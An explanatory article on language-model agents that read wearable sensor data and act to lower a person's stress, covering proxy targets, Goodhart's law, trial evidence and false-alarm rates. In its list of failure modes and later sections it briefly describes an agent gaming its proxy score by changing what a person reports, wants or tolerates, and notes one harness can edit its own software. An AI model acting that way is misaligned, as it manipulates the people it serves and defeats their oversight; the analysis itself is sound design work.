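# Agents that monitor and adjust a person's state: how the feedback loop fails, and how to limit and test it

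## How an agent reads and adjusts a person's state

A closed loop is a system that acts on a person, measures what follows and uses the measurement to choose its next action. Insulin pumps that respond to a glucose sensor work this way, and so do some brain implants. Researchers now use language models in closed loops too. The model estimates how the person is doing from the readings of a watch, ring, earpiece or headband, then suggests a breathing exercise, changes the lighting or leaves the person alone.

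*EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes an earpiece for office workers that goes through the whole cycle in a few minutes. An optical sensor in the ear tracks the pulse. Every three seconds, a phone app compares heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in timing between beats, which tends to shrink under stress) with a personal baseline, weighted 30% to population figures and 70% to the person's first five minutes of monitoring. The app infers stress if heart rate rises and variability falls, each by more than 10%, both changes persist, and the motion sensors rule out recent physical exertion. A language model then writes about 280 words of guided meditation, a synthetic voice reads them aloud, and the app checks heart rate again, adding further segments until it returns to baseline. The paper presents a demonstration, not a trial, so whether the earpiece relieves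 stress is an open question.

### The parts of the loop

Six symbols cover everything in that cycle.

| Symbol | Meaning | In EarStreAM |
|---|---|---|
| x | hidden state: the person's actual condition | how stressed the person is |
| o | observation: sensor readings and the person's own reports | heart rate, its variability, movement |
| a | action, including doing nothing | play a segment, stop, stay silent |
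| h | history: all observations and actions so far | baseline, recent readings, segments played |
| π(a∣h) | policy: the probability of each action, given the history | the threshold rules |
| r | score that stands for success | heart rate back at baseline |

The gap between x and o causes much of the trouble. No sensor measures stress, so the agent has to infer it, and the result is the state estimate. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agents built around a person's condition, breaks the inference into steps. A raised heart rate is an observation, its slow recovery after exercise is an event, possible fatigue is an inferred state, and even slower recovery if the exercise continues is a prediction. Even a confident prediction does not give the agent permission to tell the person to stop exercising. EarStreAM reduces these steps to two thresholds and a movement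 check, which makes it fast but leaves it few ways to detect that it has misread someone.

Ding and colleagues also describe what changes the hidden state from one moment to the next. The causes include the agent's action, the person's own actions, and outside events, such as a meeting ending or coffee wearing off. An agent that sees only o before and o after cannot tell these causes apart without further evidence.

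The target is the value or condition the loop tries to bring about, and the simplest policy acts in proportion to the distance from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, a review of devices that use sound, light, scent, vibration or weak currents to improve sleep, give the standard form from control theory. In the symbols used here it reads

a = K(target − o),

where K is the rule that turns the distance into an action. How strongly K responds to a given distance is the gain. The time between an action and the measurement that shows its effect is the delay. A high gain combined with a long delay makes a loop act again before the first action has had time to show.

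The score r is suspect from the start because in practice it is almost always a proxy. The outcome that matters is some feature of x over weeks or years, so r substitutes a measurable quantity for it.

### Inner and outer loops

A household thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns up the heat whenever the room gets colder than that, but a person chooses the setting. *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, an article in the Journal of Leadership Education, uses the thermostat to explain organisational theorist Chris Argyris's distinction between single-loop learning, which finds better ways to reach a given objective, and double-loop learning, which changes the objective. A similar distinction applies to systems that act on people. An inner loop works toward a fixed target, as EarStreAM does. An outer loop changes the plan, the sub-goals or the target itself, usually more slowly and based on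 what the inner loop has recorded.

*Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a modest outer loop. The system takes readings from a wearable and adjusts indoor conditions such as temperature and lighting. Every five minutes, a small language model chooses to intervene, wait or abstain. The device keeps the last five interventions with their apparent effects and draws longer-lived lessons from them, for instance that cooler air helps this person under mental load. For the first two days it relies on population defaults, and it treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. The system adapts by changing the text the model reads before each decision, not the model's weights, and ordinary software checks every proposed entry. Mun and colleagues tested the design only on simulated scenarios, so it is evidence that such a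 loop can run on a wearable-class device, but not that it helps anyone.

An outer loop that edits its own target is more dangerous than a thermostat because its faults are harder to detect. A thermostat's sensor may sit next to a radiator, or the furnace may be too strong for the room, so that the temperature swings. But the dial stays at 68, and anyone with a second thermometer can see that the room is at 75. If an outer loop changes its target to follow the person's state, comparing the two no longer reveals the fault.

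The agent also learns, so an error can last. If it credits a breathing exercise with a recovery that would have happened anyway, it stores that mistaken lesson in memory and uses it in later decisions. Any process that adjusts the policy to raise r will also favour whatever actions raise r, including those that change the person's reports, habits or wishes without addressing the underlying problem. Unlike a thermostat, which controls a room that has no opinion of it, the agent can change what the person thinks of it.

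Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, builds this distinction into a definition. Nagarajan's subject is AI assistance in devices that turn brain signals into speech, movement or treatment, and the failure in question, "neuroadaptive overfitting", occurs when more assistance improves a short-term measure while a durable goal gets worse:

ΔP(proximal) > 0 while ΔG(durable) < 0.

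The definition also requires the policy, or its effective behaviour, to change over repeated interaction. A fixed policy that helps too much counts only as over-assistance. This distinction matters for repair because an engineer can turn down a fixed policy's assistance and expect it to stay down, but a policy that adapts to a bad proxy will increase it again. The essay proposes experiments but reports none, so how often the failure occurs is unknown.

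### NeuroSkill and NeuroLoop

NeuroSkill, released in March 2026, has an outer loop written largely in plain English, whereas most outer loops in health technology change a few numbers. *NeuroSkill™* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2026) describes two pieces of software. NeuroSkill collects and stores signals from a wearable brain-computer interface. NeuroLoop is the harness, the program that repeatedly calls a language model and gives it data, instructions and tools. The person states goals in ordinary text files, which the model reads.

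The main signals are electrical recordings from the scalp and optical readings of the pulse. The system can also use sleep and activity data from Apple's health software or an Oura ring, as well as the person's calendar, according to Kosmyna and Hauptmann's later documentation for *NeuroLoop* (2026). A pretrained model converts each five seconds of recording into a vector, a list of numbers that the software uses to find earlier moments similar to the present one and retrieve their labels ("working", "quick break"). Separate formulas produce more than 40 metrics, including scores for focus, relaxation, drowsiness and cognitive load, and indices for depression and anxiety. Kosmyna and Hauptmann warn in the same documentation that these are "not validated clinical measurements". They call the accumulated record the person's State of Mind, though it is only an estimate.

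A cycle begins when the person types a message. The harness takes a snapshot of the current scores and scans the message for about 30 topics, such as stress, sleep or grief. It fetches the matching data and adds the agent's memory file. If the message suggests that a guided exercise might suit the person, the harness also loads a set of more than 100 exercises, which the software calls protocols. The language model then replies. In one example from the paper, the person writes "I feel sad", and the system pulls the current readings and recent labels, records a new label for the feeling, and answers. When the person adds that they are tired, the system also pulls the sleep data. Alerts about drowsiness, overload or an unusual heart rate can appear without a message from the person.

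Kosmyna and Hauptmann summarise the harness as a loop in which "state and asks are iteratively refined" to meet the person's objective. The state is the estimate. "Asks" most naturally means the requests, explicit or implicit, that the system takes the person to be making. So two things change from turn to turn: the agent's estimate of how the person is, and its reading of what the person wants. The second revision is what makes this an outer loop. The person's original goal stays in a file, but the working version passes through a language model's interpretation every time. (The agent can also edit parts of its own software.)

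After the model proposes a protocol, NeuroLoop waits for the person to confirm it or, in the paper's words, "can insist on it", depending on the severity of the prompt. The paper doesn't define a threshold for severity. If the protocol goes ahead, the software speaks the steps aloud, sends notifications and labels the recording as it goes.

In the demonstration version, the instruction files also tell the agent to always try to guide the person towards some action when they explicitly mention a state. In the notation above, the policy gives almost no weight to doing nothing. This conflicts with the paper's motivating example, in which a traveller stuck at Boston's airport is about to miss a celebration for their parents' wedding anniversary. Advice to take a deep breath may make the traveller angrier, and Kosmyna and Hauptmann suggest that it is better to say that help is available and then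 hold back. They want an agent that learns this from the person's reactions. Under the demonstration rule, the agent would instead send the traveller to a protocol. The rule is easy to change, but it shows how a single line of instructions can remove the option the designers thought best.

Other developers can also supply their own rules. Nous Research's *Neuroskill Bci*, a set of instructions for using NeuroSkill with a different agent, uses unvalidated scores as triggers. It treats a relaxation score below 0.30 as a sign that the person needs a stress intervention, and a focus score below 0.40 as a reason to suggest a break or a protocol.

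The NeuroSkill paper describes an architecture but reports no outcome trial. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study of a related system. Thirty adults used a stress-support chatbot that remembered data from a smart ring, and another 30 used one that remembered only past conversations. Over four weeks, perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the first group and 3.6% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were also not randomised. People joined a group by answering one of two flyers, and only one flyer offered a ring. The result justifies a larger randomised study but cannot replace one, especially for a system with different sensors, such as NeuroSkill.

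### Older closed loops

Four older technologies supply most of the evidence on how such loops behave.

In biofeedback, a machine measures a bodily signal, such as heart rate or muscle tension, and presents it as a picture or sound. The person then learns to change the signal themselves. Hummel and colleagues note that most earlier closed-loop work on stress used biofeedback, including workplace breathing exercises guided by heart rate.

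A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a health programme that uses current data about a person to decide what support to offer and when. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) gives the example of a stop-smoking study, which had a decision point every two waking hours and three options: an easy coping exercise, a harder one, or no prompt. The short-term aim was for participants to use a coping strategy within the hour, and the long-term aim was for them to go seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

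Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. An algorithm reads the sensor every few minutes and raises, lowers or suspends the flow of insulin to keep glucose near a set target, though in most systems the person still tells the system about meals. Researchers have also tried language models in this role on simulated patients.

Conventional deep brain stimulators send the same pulses all day. Adaptive ones also record brain activity, such as a rhythm linked to stiffness and slowness in Parkinson's disease, and strengthen or weaken the pulses as that activity changes.

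A device labelled "closed loop" may not be one. Liu and colleagues set three conditions for closed-loop sleep devices: the device monitors the sleeper in real time, its stimulation demonstrably affects sleep, and it keeps adjusting the stimulation based on what it measures. A device that plays constant pink noise all night clearly doesn't meet these conditions. A device that waits for a certain brain rhythm and then runs a fixed programme also fails, though less obviously. In one published scheme, a particular ratio of brain rhythms, sustained for 30 seconds, triggers ten minutes of electrical stimulation and pink noise, and the programme doesn't change in response to the sleeper's later brain activity.

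Liu and colleagues checked existing strategies against their definition and found that several studies used only this kind of trigger, without adjusting to the effect of their own stimulation. Most of the strategies did respond to feedback, but through fixed rules. For example, one device releases a scent while the sleeper is awake or in light sleep, and stops in deep or dreaming sleep. This is an inner loop, but if the scent kept the sleeper awake, the device would release more of it. A separate review that they cite found closed-loop methods in only 20 of 148 studies of sleep and stimulation.

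It is unclear whether NeuroLoop passes this test. It reads the person's state at every message, but the documented sequence doesn't require it to check whether the last protocol worked. It can fetch comparisons between sessions, but it relies on the language model to interpret them correctly.

Loops that act on people go wrong in six main ways:

- Wrong target: the stress score falls while the thing the person cares about stays where it was, or gets worse.
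- False alarm: the agent acts on a mistaken estimate. Gazi, in *Agentic Wearables*, gives the case of a system that tells a relaxed person to de-stress, after which the person trusts it less and may stop using it.
- Over-correction: the agent acts so strongly or so often that the state passes the target or begins to swing around it.
- False credit: the person recovers unaided, and the agent records a success for whatever it happened to do.
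- Goal drift: after many small revisions the agent pursues a goal that the person never gave it.
- Undue influence: the agent improves its score by changing what the person reports, wants or puts up with.

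## Choosing the target when a stress score stands in for well-being

Loops built around wearables usually use a stress score as the proxy for well-being, and most such scores are based on the pulse. The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's involuntary functions, has a sympathetic branch that speeds up the heart for action and a parasympathetic branch that slows it. Both act on the heart all the time, and heart rate variability reflects their combined effect. In *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions*, Vann-Adibe, Tsui and colleagues (2025) explain that higher variability suggests the body can settle quickly after a strain.

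Skin conductance measures sweat, because damp skin conducts a small current better than dry skin. The sympathetic nervous system drives the sweat glands. An electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up voltages at the scalp from large groups of brain cells firing together, and software sorts them by frequency. Muse, a popular meditation headband, does this with two sensors on the forehead and two behind the ears. Its algorithm is private, but Treves, Bajwa and colleagues think it probably rewards two of the slower rhythms, alpha and theta (*Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation*, 2025). The app classes the result as active, neutral or calm and plays sounds to match.

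All three signals change with arousal, meaning how activated the body is, and distress is only one cause of arousal. Exercise is another. Garmin's watches stop calculating stress when they detect physical activity, but posture and time of day may still affect the result, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. Caffeine also affects the heart, so some researchers forbid it before a recording. In one study covered by the review *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression*, participants had to go without caffeine and cigarettes for at least three hours.

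A mild immune response can raise a stress score even in someone who feels well. Guan and colleagues, cited in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), found that heart rate and Garmin stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, including in people who reported no side effects. Excitement has a similar effect. Android Authority reported that the Garmin worn by Eiko Fried, one of Siepe's co-authors, registered stress at the gym and while he caught up with an old friend at a wedding. Measurements can also mislead in the other direction. Bose (2026) points out in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* that drowsy or dissociated people can produce the same "calm" EEG and smooth heart rhythm as people who are awake and at ease.

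Breathing exercises are the most common intervention, but slow breathing raises heart rate variability directly, probably through a reflex that adjusts the heart to changes in blood pressure. An agent that suggests a breathing exercise and then checks variability is therefore likely to record an improvement whether or not the person feels better.

### How well stress scores match reported stress

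Siepe and colleagues gave Garmin watches to students in the Netherlands for 85 days and asked them four times a day how far they agreed with the statement "I feel stressed right now". The stress analysis covered 730 of them. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing for that student), the watch's stress score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. One extra point on the seven-point questionnaire corresponded to about half a point on the watch's 100-point scale. The score varied far more with the time of day. At the same level of reported stress, it was about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning, and about 23 points higher in the evening. For a substantial number of students, the score fell slightly as they reported more stress.

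Careless answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the same students' sleep ratings tracked the watch's readings ten times as strongly as their stress ratings did (0.26). Their tiredness ratings fell in between, at 0.082 in the expected direction. But the students reported little stress for the watch to detect. Their average answer to the single stress question was 2.4 out of 7, and the study had excluded applicants with moderate or severe depression. It also used only one device, a model from about 2018, as Notebookcheck noted.

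About 57% of all stress readings fell between 0 and 25, the band that Garmin labels as rest, and the distribution drops off sharply at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer wanted to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If so, the score was already designed partly to keep customers satisfied, before any agent tries to lower it.

Van der Mee and colleagues, in *Are you stressed or just excited?*, followed 95 students for 28 days and found that the same Garmin score rose with strong and moderate positive emotions and fell with calm, but had no association with negative emotions, even intense ones. They call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading. Rosenbach and colleagues, in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), found only a marginal link between the score and reported stress, and plain heart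 rate did better than the score Garmin computes from it.

Even with a better sensor, a stress score may not match how a person feels. Rueda, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Monitoring and Intervention Suite for Stress in Frontline Nurses*, put 99 nurses through a stressful hospital scene in virtual reality, showed them a short video on coping, and ran the scene again. The nurses reported less distress the second time, but their heart rate variability, measured with laboratory-grade heart recordings, did not differ significantly between the runs. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the video or familiarity with the scene reduced the reported distress, but the mismatch with the heart measure is there in either case.

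### Goodhart's law and the proxy condition

A weak correlation with well-being is one reason to distrust a target, and Goodhart's law is another, which applies even when the correlation starts out strong. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A correlation describes what happened while nobody was trying to change the score. An agent that chooses actions for their effect on the score will find the ones that change it most, and these may not be the ones that produced the correlation.

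Bose states the condition for failure in terms of policies. With r for the proxy score and V for the outcome that matters, a proxy fails when

arg max E[r] ≠ arg max E[V],

where each side stands for the policy π that makes the expected value as large as possible. In other words, the best way to raise the score differs from the best way to help the person. Bose has in mind the wearer of a meditation device, who gradually learns whatever habit earns the pleasant sound. When a language-model agent runs the loop, there are two learners, since the agent adjusts its suggestions while the person adjusts to the agent.

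This condition is too easy to meet to be a useful test. The best policy for almost any proxy differs a little from the ideal one, and often the difference barely reduces V. A designer needs to know how much V the person loses when the agent follows r, and whether that loss grows as the agent gets better at maximizing r.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, offer a way to ask this. They split the metric M into the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

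M = G + ξ.

For a stress score, M could be the fall in the score, G the real benefit, and ξ everything else that lowers the score, such as sitting still, dozing off or cancelling plans. To represent optimisation, they consider only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raise m. They distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: M stays correlated with G, and G heads for its maximum.
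- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but G still heads for its maximum.
- Weak: the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum, however high M goes.
- Strong: the expected value of G falls to its minimum.

If G and ξ both follow bell curves, the expected benefit grows in proportion to the threshold, E[G | M > m] ≈ k·m, with

k = (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)).

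Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Then k is 0.8, so each extra point of score brings 0.8 of a point of benefit. The person keeps gaining as the score rises, even though the correlation between score and benefit vanishes among the highest scores, which could alarm someone checking the data. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this benign case for bell curves in which the benefit varies more than the discrepancy.

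If the proviso fails, k can be negative. Suppose the benefit has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that whatever lowers the score artificially also tends to hurt the person. Then k is −0.25, and the person loses one point of benefit for every four points of improvement in the score.

Optimisation can also fail when extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme benefits. If the two are unrelated, the result is the weak effect, where pushing the score further stops helping because most very high scores come from the discrepancy. If large discrepancies go together with small benefits, the effect can be strong. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(s−1), where m is the threshold and s describes how quickly extreme discrepancies become rare. With s at 3, doubling m cuts the expected goal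 to a quarter. A larger s makes the decline faster, so a proxy with rarer extreme discrepancies is not always safer.

These results describe what happens as a score improves without limit, and a stress score that stops at 0 cannot do that. They therefore do not predict that a particular wearable will fail, but they give its designer a reason to check whether the actions that lower the score most also tend to harm the person.

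### A worked example

Suppose a person will sing a solo at a concert tonight. They care about it and dread it. All the figures here are invented.

| Action | Fall in stress score | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercise, then the concert | 8 points | +1 |
| Skipping the concert | 15 points | −2 |
| No intervention, then the concert | 0 points | 0 |

An agent that maximises the fall in the score recommends skipping the concert, while one that maximises well-being recommends the breathing exercise. The wrong objective therefore leaves the person three units worse off, at −2 instead of +1. It also ranks leaving the person alone last, even though that is better for them than skipping the concert.

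A longer horizon may correct the choice. Suppose the person wakes up the next day ashamed of having let the choir down, and the score rises by 10 points. Over two days, skipping the concert lowers the score by a total of 5 points and breathing lowers it by 8, so the same objective now selects breathing. Any later rise of more than 7 points would be enough. But the correction works only if the shame affects the pulse. If it doesn't, and the person faces the same choice every week for ten weeks, skipping lowers the score by a total of 150 points and breathing by 80. The longer horizon then increases skipping's lead from 7 points to 70, even though skipping lowers well-being by 20 units over the ten weeks and breathing would raise it by 10.

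A second measure can help by covering what the pulse doesn't show. Suppose the person rates each evening how worthwhile the day was, and this rating matches the well-being column. The agent then maximises the fall in the stress score plus w times the rating, where w is the weight on the rating. Breathing totals 8 + w and skipping the concert totals 15 − 2w, so breathing wins if w is more than about 2.3. With a weight of 3, the totals are 11 and 9. With a weight of 2, they are 10 and 11, so the agent cancels the concert again. A designer who doesn't trust anyone to pick the weight can use the rating as a veto instead, ruling out any action that the agent expects to lower it.

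### Bose's case against meditation wearables

The invented agent goes wrong because of one choice. Bose argues that meditation wearables go wrong by design, because they reward a bodily signal instead of the benefit they advertise. Bose is a single independent researcher, and the paper argues from a review of earlier work, with no new experiment.

The first of its three failures, proxy mismatch, occurs when the signal does not correspond to the benefit even in principle. Bose has used the Unyte IOM2, a breathing game controlled by a pulse sensor on the ear, and observes that a player can score well while mentally writing a shopping list. The second, strategy shortcutting, occurs when the wearer finds an easier way to produce the signal. Small jaw movements can alter an EEG reading, and breathing six times a minute earns a good heart-rhythm score whatever the person is thinking about. The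 most worrying shortcut is suppression, because a person who learns to damp down emotion may produce the same signals as one who has become calmer. The device may not detect the difference, and the wearer may not notice it either. The third, transfer failure, occurs when the wearer is calmer only while the device is on.

Bose sorts possible targets into four tiers according to how well a sensor can measure them.

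| Tier | What a sensor can do | Example | Consequence for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure it reliably now | The moment the mind starts to wander | Suitable as a main target |
| 2 | Pick up a candidate signal | A theta rhythm over the front of the brain | Needs individual calibration and trials against sham feedback |
| 3 | Not yet tell it from a similar state | Equanimity as opposed to suppression | Needs the person's own account |
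| 4 | Perhaps never measure it from outside | Forms of awareness described in Tibetan Buddhism | Supports no claim by any device |

Four design criteria follow. A device should have a single measurable target, and Bose proposes the onset of mind-wandering. It should give only a neutral cue when the mind wanders, and should not reward calm with scores, badges or pleasant sounds. It should detect distraction from half-second stretches of EEG, and use heart rate variability and breathing, which take several seconds to change, only to assess the person's general condition. It should be judged mainly by how well the person practices without it. Bose finds no current product that meets all four.

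The second criterion does not rule out shortcuts. Bose argues that without a reward there is no shortcut to learn, but a person might learn to avoid a tone that interrupts meditation by holding the jaw still. The first criterion also depends on mind-wandering belonging in Tier 1, at least for a headband. Treves and colleagues note that whole-brain scans can predict mind-wandering within one person, but that the brain patterns differ widely between people. Predicting it from a few dry electrodes is much harder. Bose concedes that even a classifier trained on one wearer for two weeks may perform poorly.

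Some of the criticism of existing products is also too strong. Bose writes that no evidence links high scores on Muse's calm measure to better meditation outcomes. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation*, a review, describes a study in which the periods that Muse classed as mind-wandering were associated with errors in counting breaths. Muse's readings during home practice also accounted for about 30% of the differences between people in self-reported mindfulness and related traits. These findings are evidence that the signal carries some information about attention, but they don't show that rewarding the signal improves attention.

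### What trials of biofeedback and neurofeedback found

Bose claims that "all current systems" in this class share the flaw. This is close to right as a description of what the devices reward. Controlled trials can test whether the failures that should follow actually occur, and their results differ for the heart and the brain.

In heart rate variability biofeedback, people watch their own heart rhythm and learn to breathe at the pace that makes it vary most, usually about six breaths a minute. Vann-Adibe and colleagues pooled studies in which people practised at home. Compared with a waiting list or ordinary care, training raised the proxy, heart rate variability (an effect of 0.44, where 0.5 counts as medium), and reduced depression (0.41). Perceived stress, the outcome most often advertised, did not change significantly.

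Both halves of that result are uncertain. Only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so hope may account for some of the drop in depression. For stress, an earlier meta-analysis cited in *Effects of a brief resonance frequency breathing intervention on heart rate variability* found a large benefit over control conditions (0.83). Panayotova and Velikova (2026), in *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, followed 47 students for about three months. Stress in the biofeedback group fell by more than a standard deviation, but the difference between the groups had narrowed by the end. Without the comparison group, readers would have attributed the whole fall to the training.

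The best counterexample to Bose comes from addiction treatment. In *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback for Substance Use Disorder* (2025), Eddie, Nguyen and colleagues tested a wearable patch for eight weeks by randomly assigning 115 adults to ordinary treatment with or without it. Newer devices of this kind detect low heart rate variability and cue the wearer to adjust their breathing (Harvard Gazette, *Wearable patch reduces cravings for alcohol and drugs*, 2025). Craving and negative mood fell in the group with the patch and rose in the group without it (HealthDay, *Heart rate variability biofeedback improves early substance use disorder recovery*, 2025). People with the patch were also less likely to drink or take drugs after a craving (HMP Global Learning Network, *Heart rate variability biofeedback may reduce craving and substance use*).

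In this trial the benefit extended to drinking, an outcome outside the device's own signal. The trial had no placebo group, though, and Eddie and colleagues want one in the next trial, as well as evidence on longer-term effects. A smaller randomised trial in breast cancer survivors, *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Training Can Improve Menopausal Symptoms and Psychological Well-Being*, compared biofeedback with both an active control and a waiting list. It found higher resting variability and improvements in a range of symptoms, with effects sustained over a six-month follow-up. With 20 women in each group, the trial is too small to be conclusive, but it is evidence against claiming that every such system improves only its own signal.

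Results for consumer EEG devices are closer to Bose's conclusion, though for different reasons. Treves and colleagues combined 16 randomised trials of neurofeedback during meditation, most of them using Muse and most comparing neurofeedback with a meditation app. People who used the devices reported slightly less psychological distress, with an effect size of 0.16 to 0.29 depending on how strictly the analysis allowed for unreported results. Mindfulness did not improve (0.02), and neither did the brain signal the devices were supposed to train (−0.01) in the three trials that reported it.

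That last number is a problem for Bose's theory that the brain becomes good at earning the reward by whatever means it can find. People in these trials did not get better at earning it than the control groups did, so they could not have been over-optimising the score. Treves and colleagues think the drop in distress may be a placebo effect of wearing impressive technology, and no trial in their analysis used sham feedback to rule this out.

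Clinical neurofeedback has a similar weakness. The review *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that neurofeedback's benefit for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis counts only ratings by people who probably did not know who had received the treatment. Bose therefore seems too generous in treating this use as a case where the basic design works.

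The claim about all current systems is therefore right about their design, but it doesn't predict whether they help people. Heart rate variability biofeedback rewards a proxy and may still help some people with depression or craving. Consumer neurofeedback also rewards a proxy, but no one has yet shown that people learn to control that proxy.

### The RELAX pilot

RELAX is more like the agents described earlier than biofeedback is, because it monitors for stress and chooses an intervention. *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of RELAX with 46 employees in Austria and Germany over two three-week phases.

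The participants wore a pulse sensor on a band, and a phone app checked two measures of their heart rate variability. One was the LF/HF ratio, which compares slow with fast fluctuations and is read by some researchers as a sign of sympathetic activity. The app recorded a stress event when, for two five-minute windows in a row, this ratio was in the top quarter of the person's own range and the second measure was in the bottom quarter. A low mood rating could also trigger one. The app then asked the person a few questions to select one of 179 short exercises, and used people's ratings of the exercises to adjust its later choices. On average, each participant received about ten exercises in six weeks.

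Two of the self-reported measures improved. The weekly average of daily chronic stress fell from 3.13 in the first week to 2.92 in the last, and the arousal that people remembered from their most recent stressful event fell from 4.38 to 4.03. The LF/HF ratio, which should have fallen if the body was under less strain, rose from 1.52 to 1.80. Work-related distress, mood and the other variability measures did not change significantly.

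These results don't show whether the app reduced stress, because everyone used it. The second phase randomised people only between a version that adapted to the individual's ratings and one that adapted to the whole group's, and the two performed equally. A quieter month at work could have lowered the self-reports, and so could the way people answered, since they chose when to fill in the momentary questionnaires and had to recall the rest. The rise in the ratio is also weak evidence, because the sensors captured only about half of the possible data, some analyses included as few as 22 people, and researchers dispute whether the ratio measures stress at all, particularly in recordings from daily life.

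The app used the ratio as a trigger but learned from people's ratings of the exercises. Nothing in it was designed to push the ratio up or down, so the pilot doesn't demonstrate Goodhart's law either. It does show how much can depend on the choice of target. An agent scored on the ratio would have recorded six weeks of failure and searched for a stronger intervention, while the same agent scored on the daily questionnaire would have recorded a modest success and continued as before.

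### Choosing among targets

A single physiological score is defensible as a target if controlled trials show that the intervention improves both the score and the outcome that matters. The evidence on heart rate variability and depression comes closest to meeting this standard, but it comes from a course of daily training and provides little support for an agent that intervenes whenever a number dips. The Garmin score is unsuitable as a target for moment-to-moment felt stress because it does not measure that stress well.

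A target range limits the damage a poor score can do. The agent acts only when the score leaves the range and gets no credit for pushing it further once it is back inside. In the concert example, suppose the score is 60 and the range's upper limit is 55. Breathing brings the score to 52 and skipping the concert brings it to 45. Both count as equally good, so the agent can pick whichever disturbs the person's plans less. The protection is only partial, because if the score starts at 65, breathing leaves it at 57 and only skipping the concert gets it into range. A range for a stress score should also have a lower limit, since a very low reading may mean the person is falling asleep, and both limits should follow the person's usual values for that hour. Given the daily rise that Siepe and colleagues found, a fixed threshold would trigger breathing exercises every afternoon.

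Combining several measures works best when they go wrong for different reasons. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies as a remedy for Goodhart's law but leave it for future research. A watch that combines heart rate, heart rate variability and a stress score gets all three from one pulse sensor, and a happy reunion will make all three indicate stress. The person's evening rating, or a record of whether they did what they had planned, adds information that excitement does not distort in the same way.

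A person's own report is the closest measure of felt stress, but answering frequent questions is a burden. Relatively few of the smartphone questions that researchers use have robust evidence behind them, according to the review *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*. Many come from questionnaires about the past week or month, with only the time frame changed. An agent that learns from reports may also learn to influence them.

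Still, the score and the person's report can serve different purposes. Bose's most useful distinction is between rewarding a signal and using it to detect an event. On that view, a high reading on the way to the concert gives the agent a reason to ask how the person is. If the person answers "nervous, but I want to do this", the agent has nothing to correct.

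## Deciding when to act and how strongly

Asking people how they feel is itself an intervention, and an agent that asks too often will soon get careless answers or none. How often it asks needlessly depends on its detector and on how rarely the person needs help, which no designer controls.

### False alarms

Divide a waking day of 16 hours into 192 five-minute windows, and suppose that 10 of them call for help. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 80% of those 10 windows. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of the other 182. Over the day this gives:

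- True alarms: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- False alarms: 0.10 × 182 ≈ 18
- Share of alarms that are right: 8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the detector's alarms are false, even though both of its percentages sound respectable, because there are so many more quiet windows in which it can make a mistake. On an easier day, when the person needs help in only two windows, the detector still raises about 21 alarms, nearly as many as on a bad day, and fewer than two of them are correct.

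Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all 10 windows, only about 35% of its alarms would be correct. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms to about two, so four alarms in five would be correct. The usual way to raise specificity is to demand stronger evidence before acting, which means missing more real cases. RELAX waits for two suspicious windows in a row, which works well if errors in neighbouring windows are unrelated. They are often related, because something like a cup of coffee can affect many windows in succession.

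Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the agent does next. With 8 well-timed actions for every 18 mistimed ones, acting on every alarm does more good than harm only if the benefit of a well-timed action is more than 2.25 times the harm of a mistimed one. Dimming a lamp might meet that threshold. Interrupting someone during an exam probably wouldn't, and an unneeded dose of insulin could put someone in hospital.

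### When a correct alarm still needs no response

The arithmetic depends on knowing which windows call for help, and detecting stress correctly isn't enough to identify them. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers, both PhD students, wore smartwatches for 22 days and described what was going on whenever the watch detected a bodily sign of stress. They logged 98 events and wanted a chatbot's help with 22 of them, roughly one in five.

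Some of the other events were pleasant or neutral, but the researchers wanted help with only 20 of the 43 negative ones. They didn't want help with "Rushing to catch a flight" or "Feeling hungry", because they could manage alone or the trouble would soon be over. They sometimes turned to the chatbot for problems with code and sometimes didn't, so an agent that correctly identified the cause would still have had to guess whether they wanted help.

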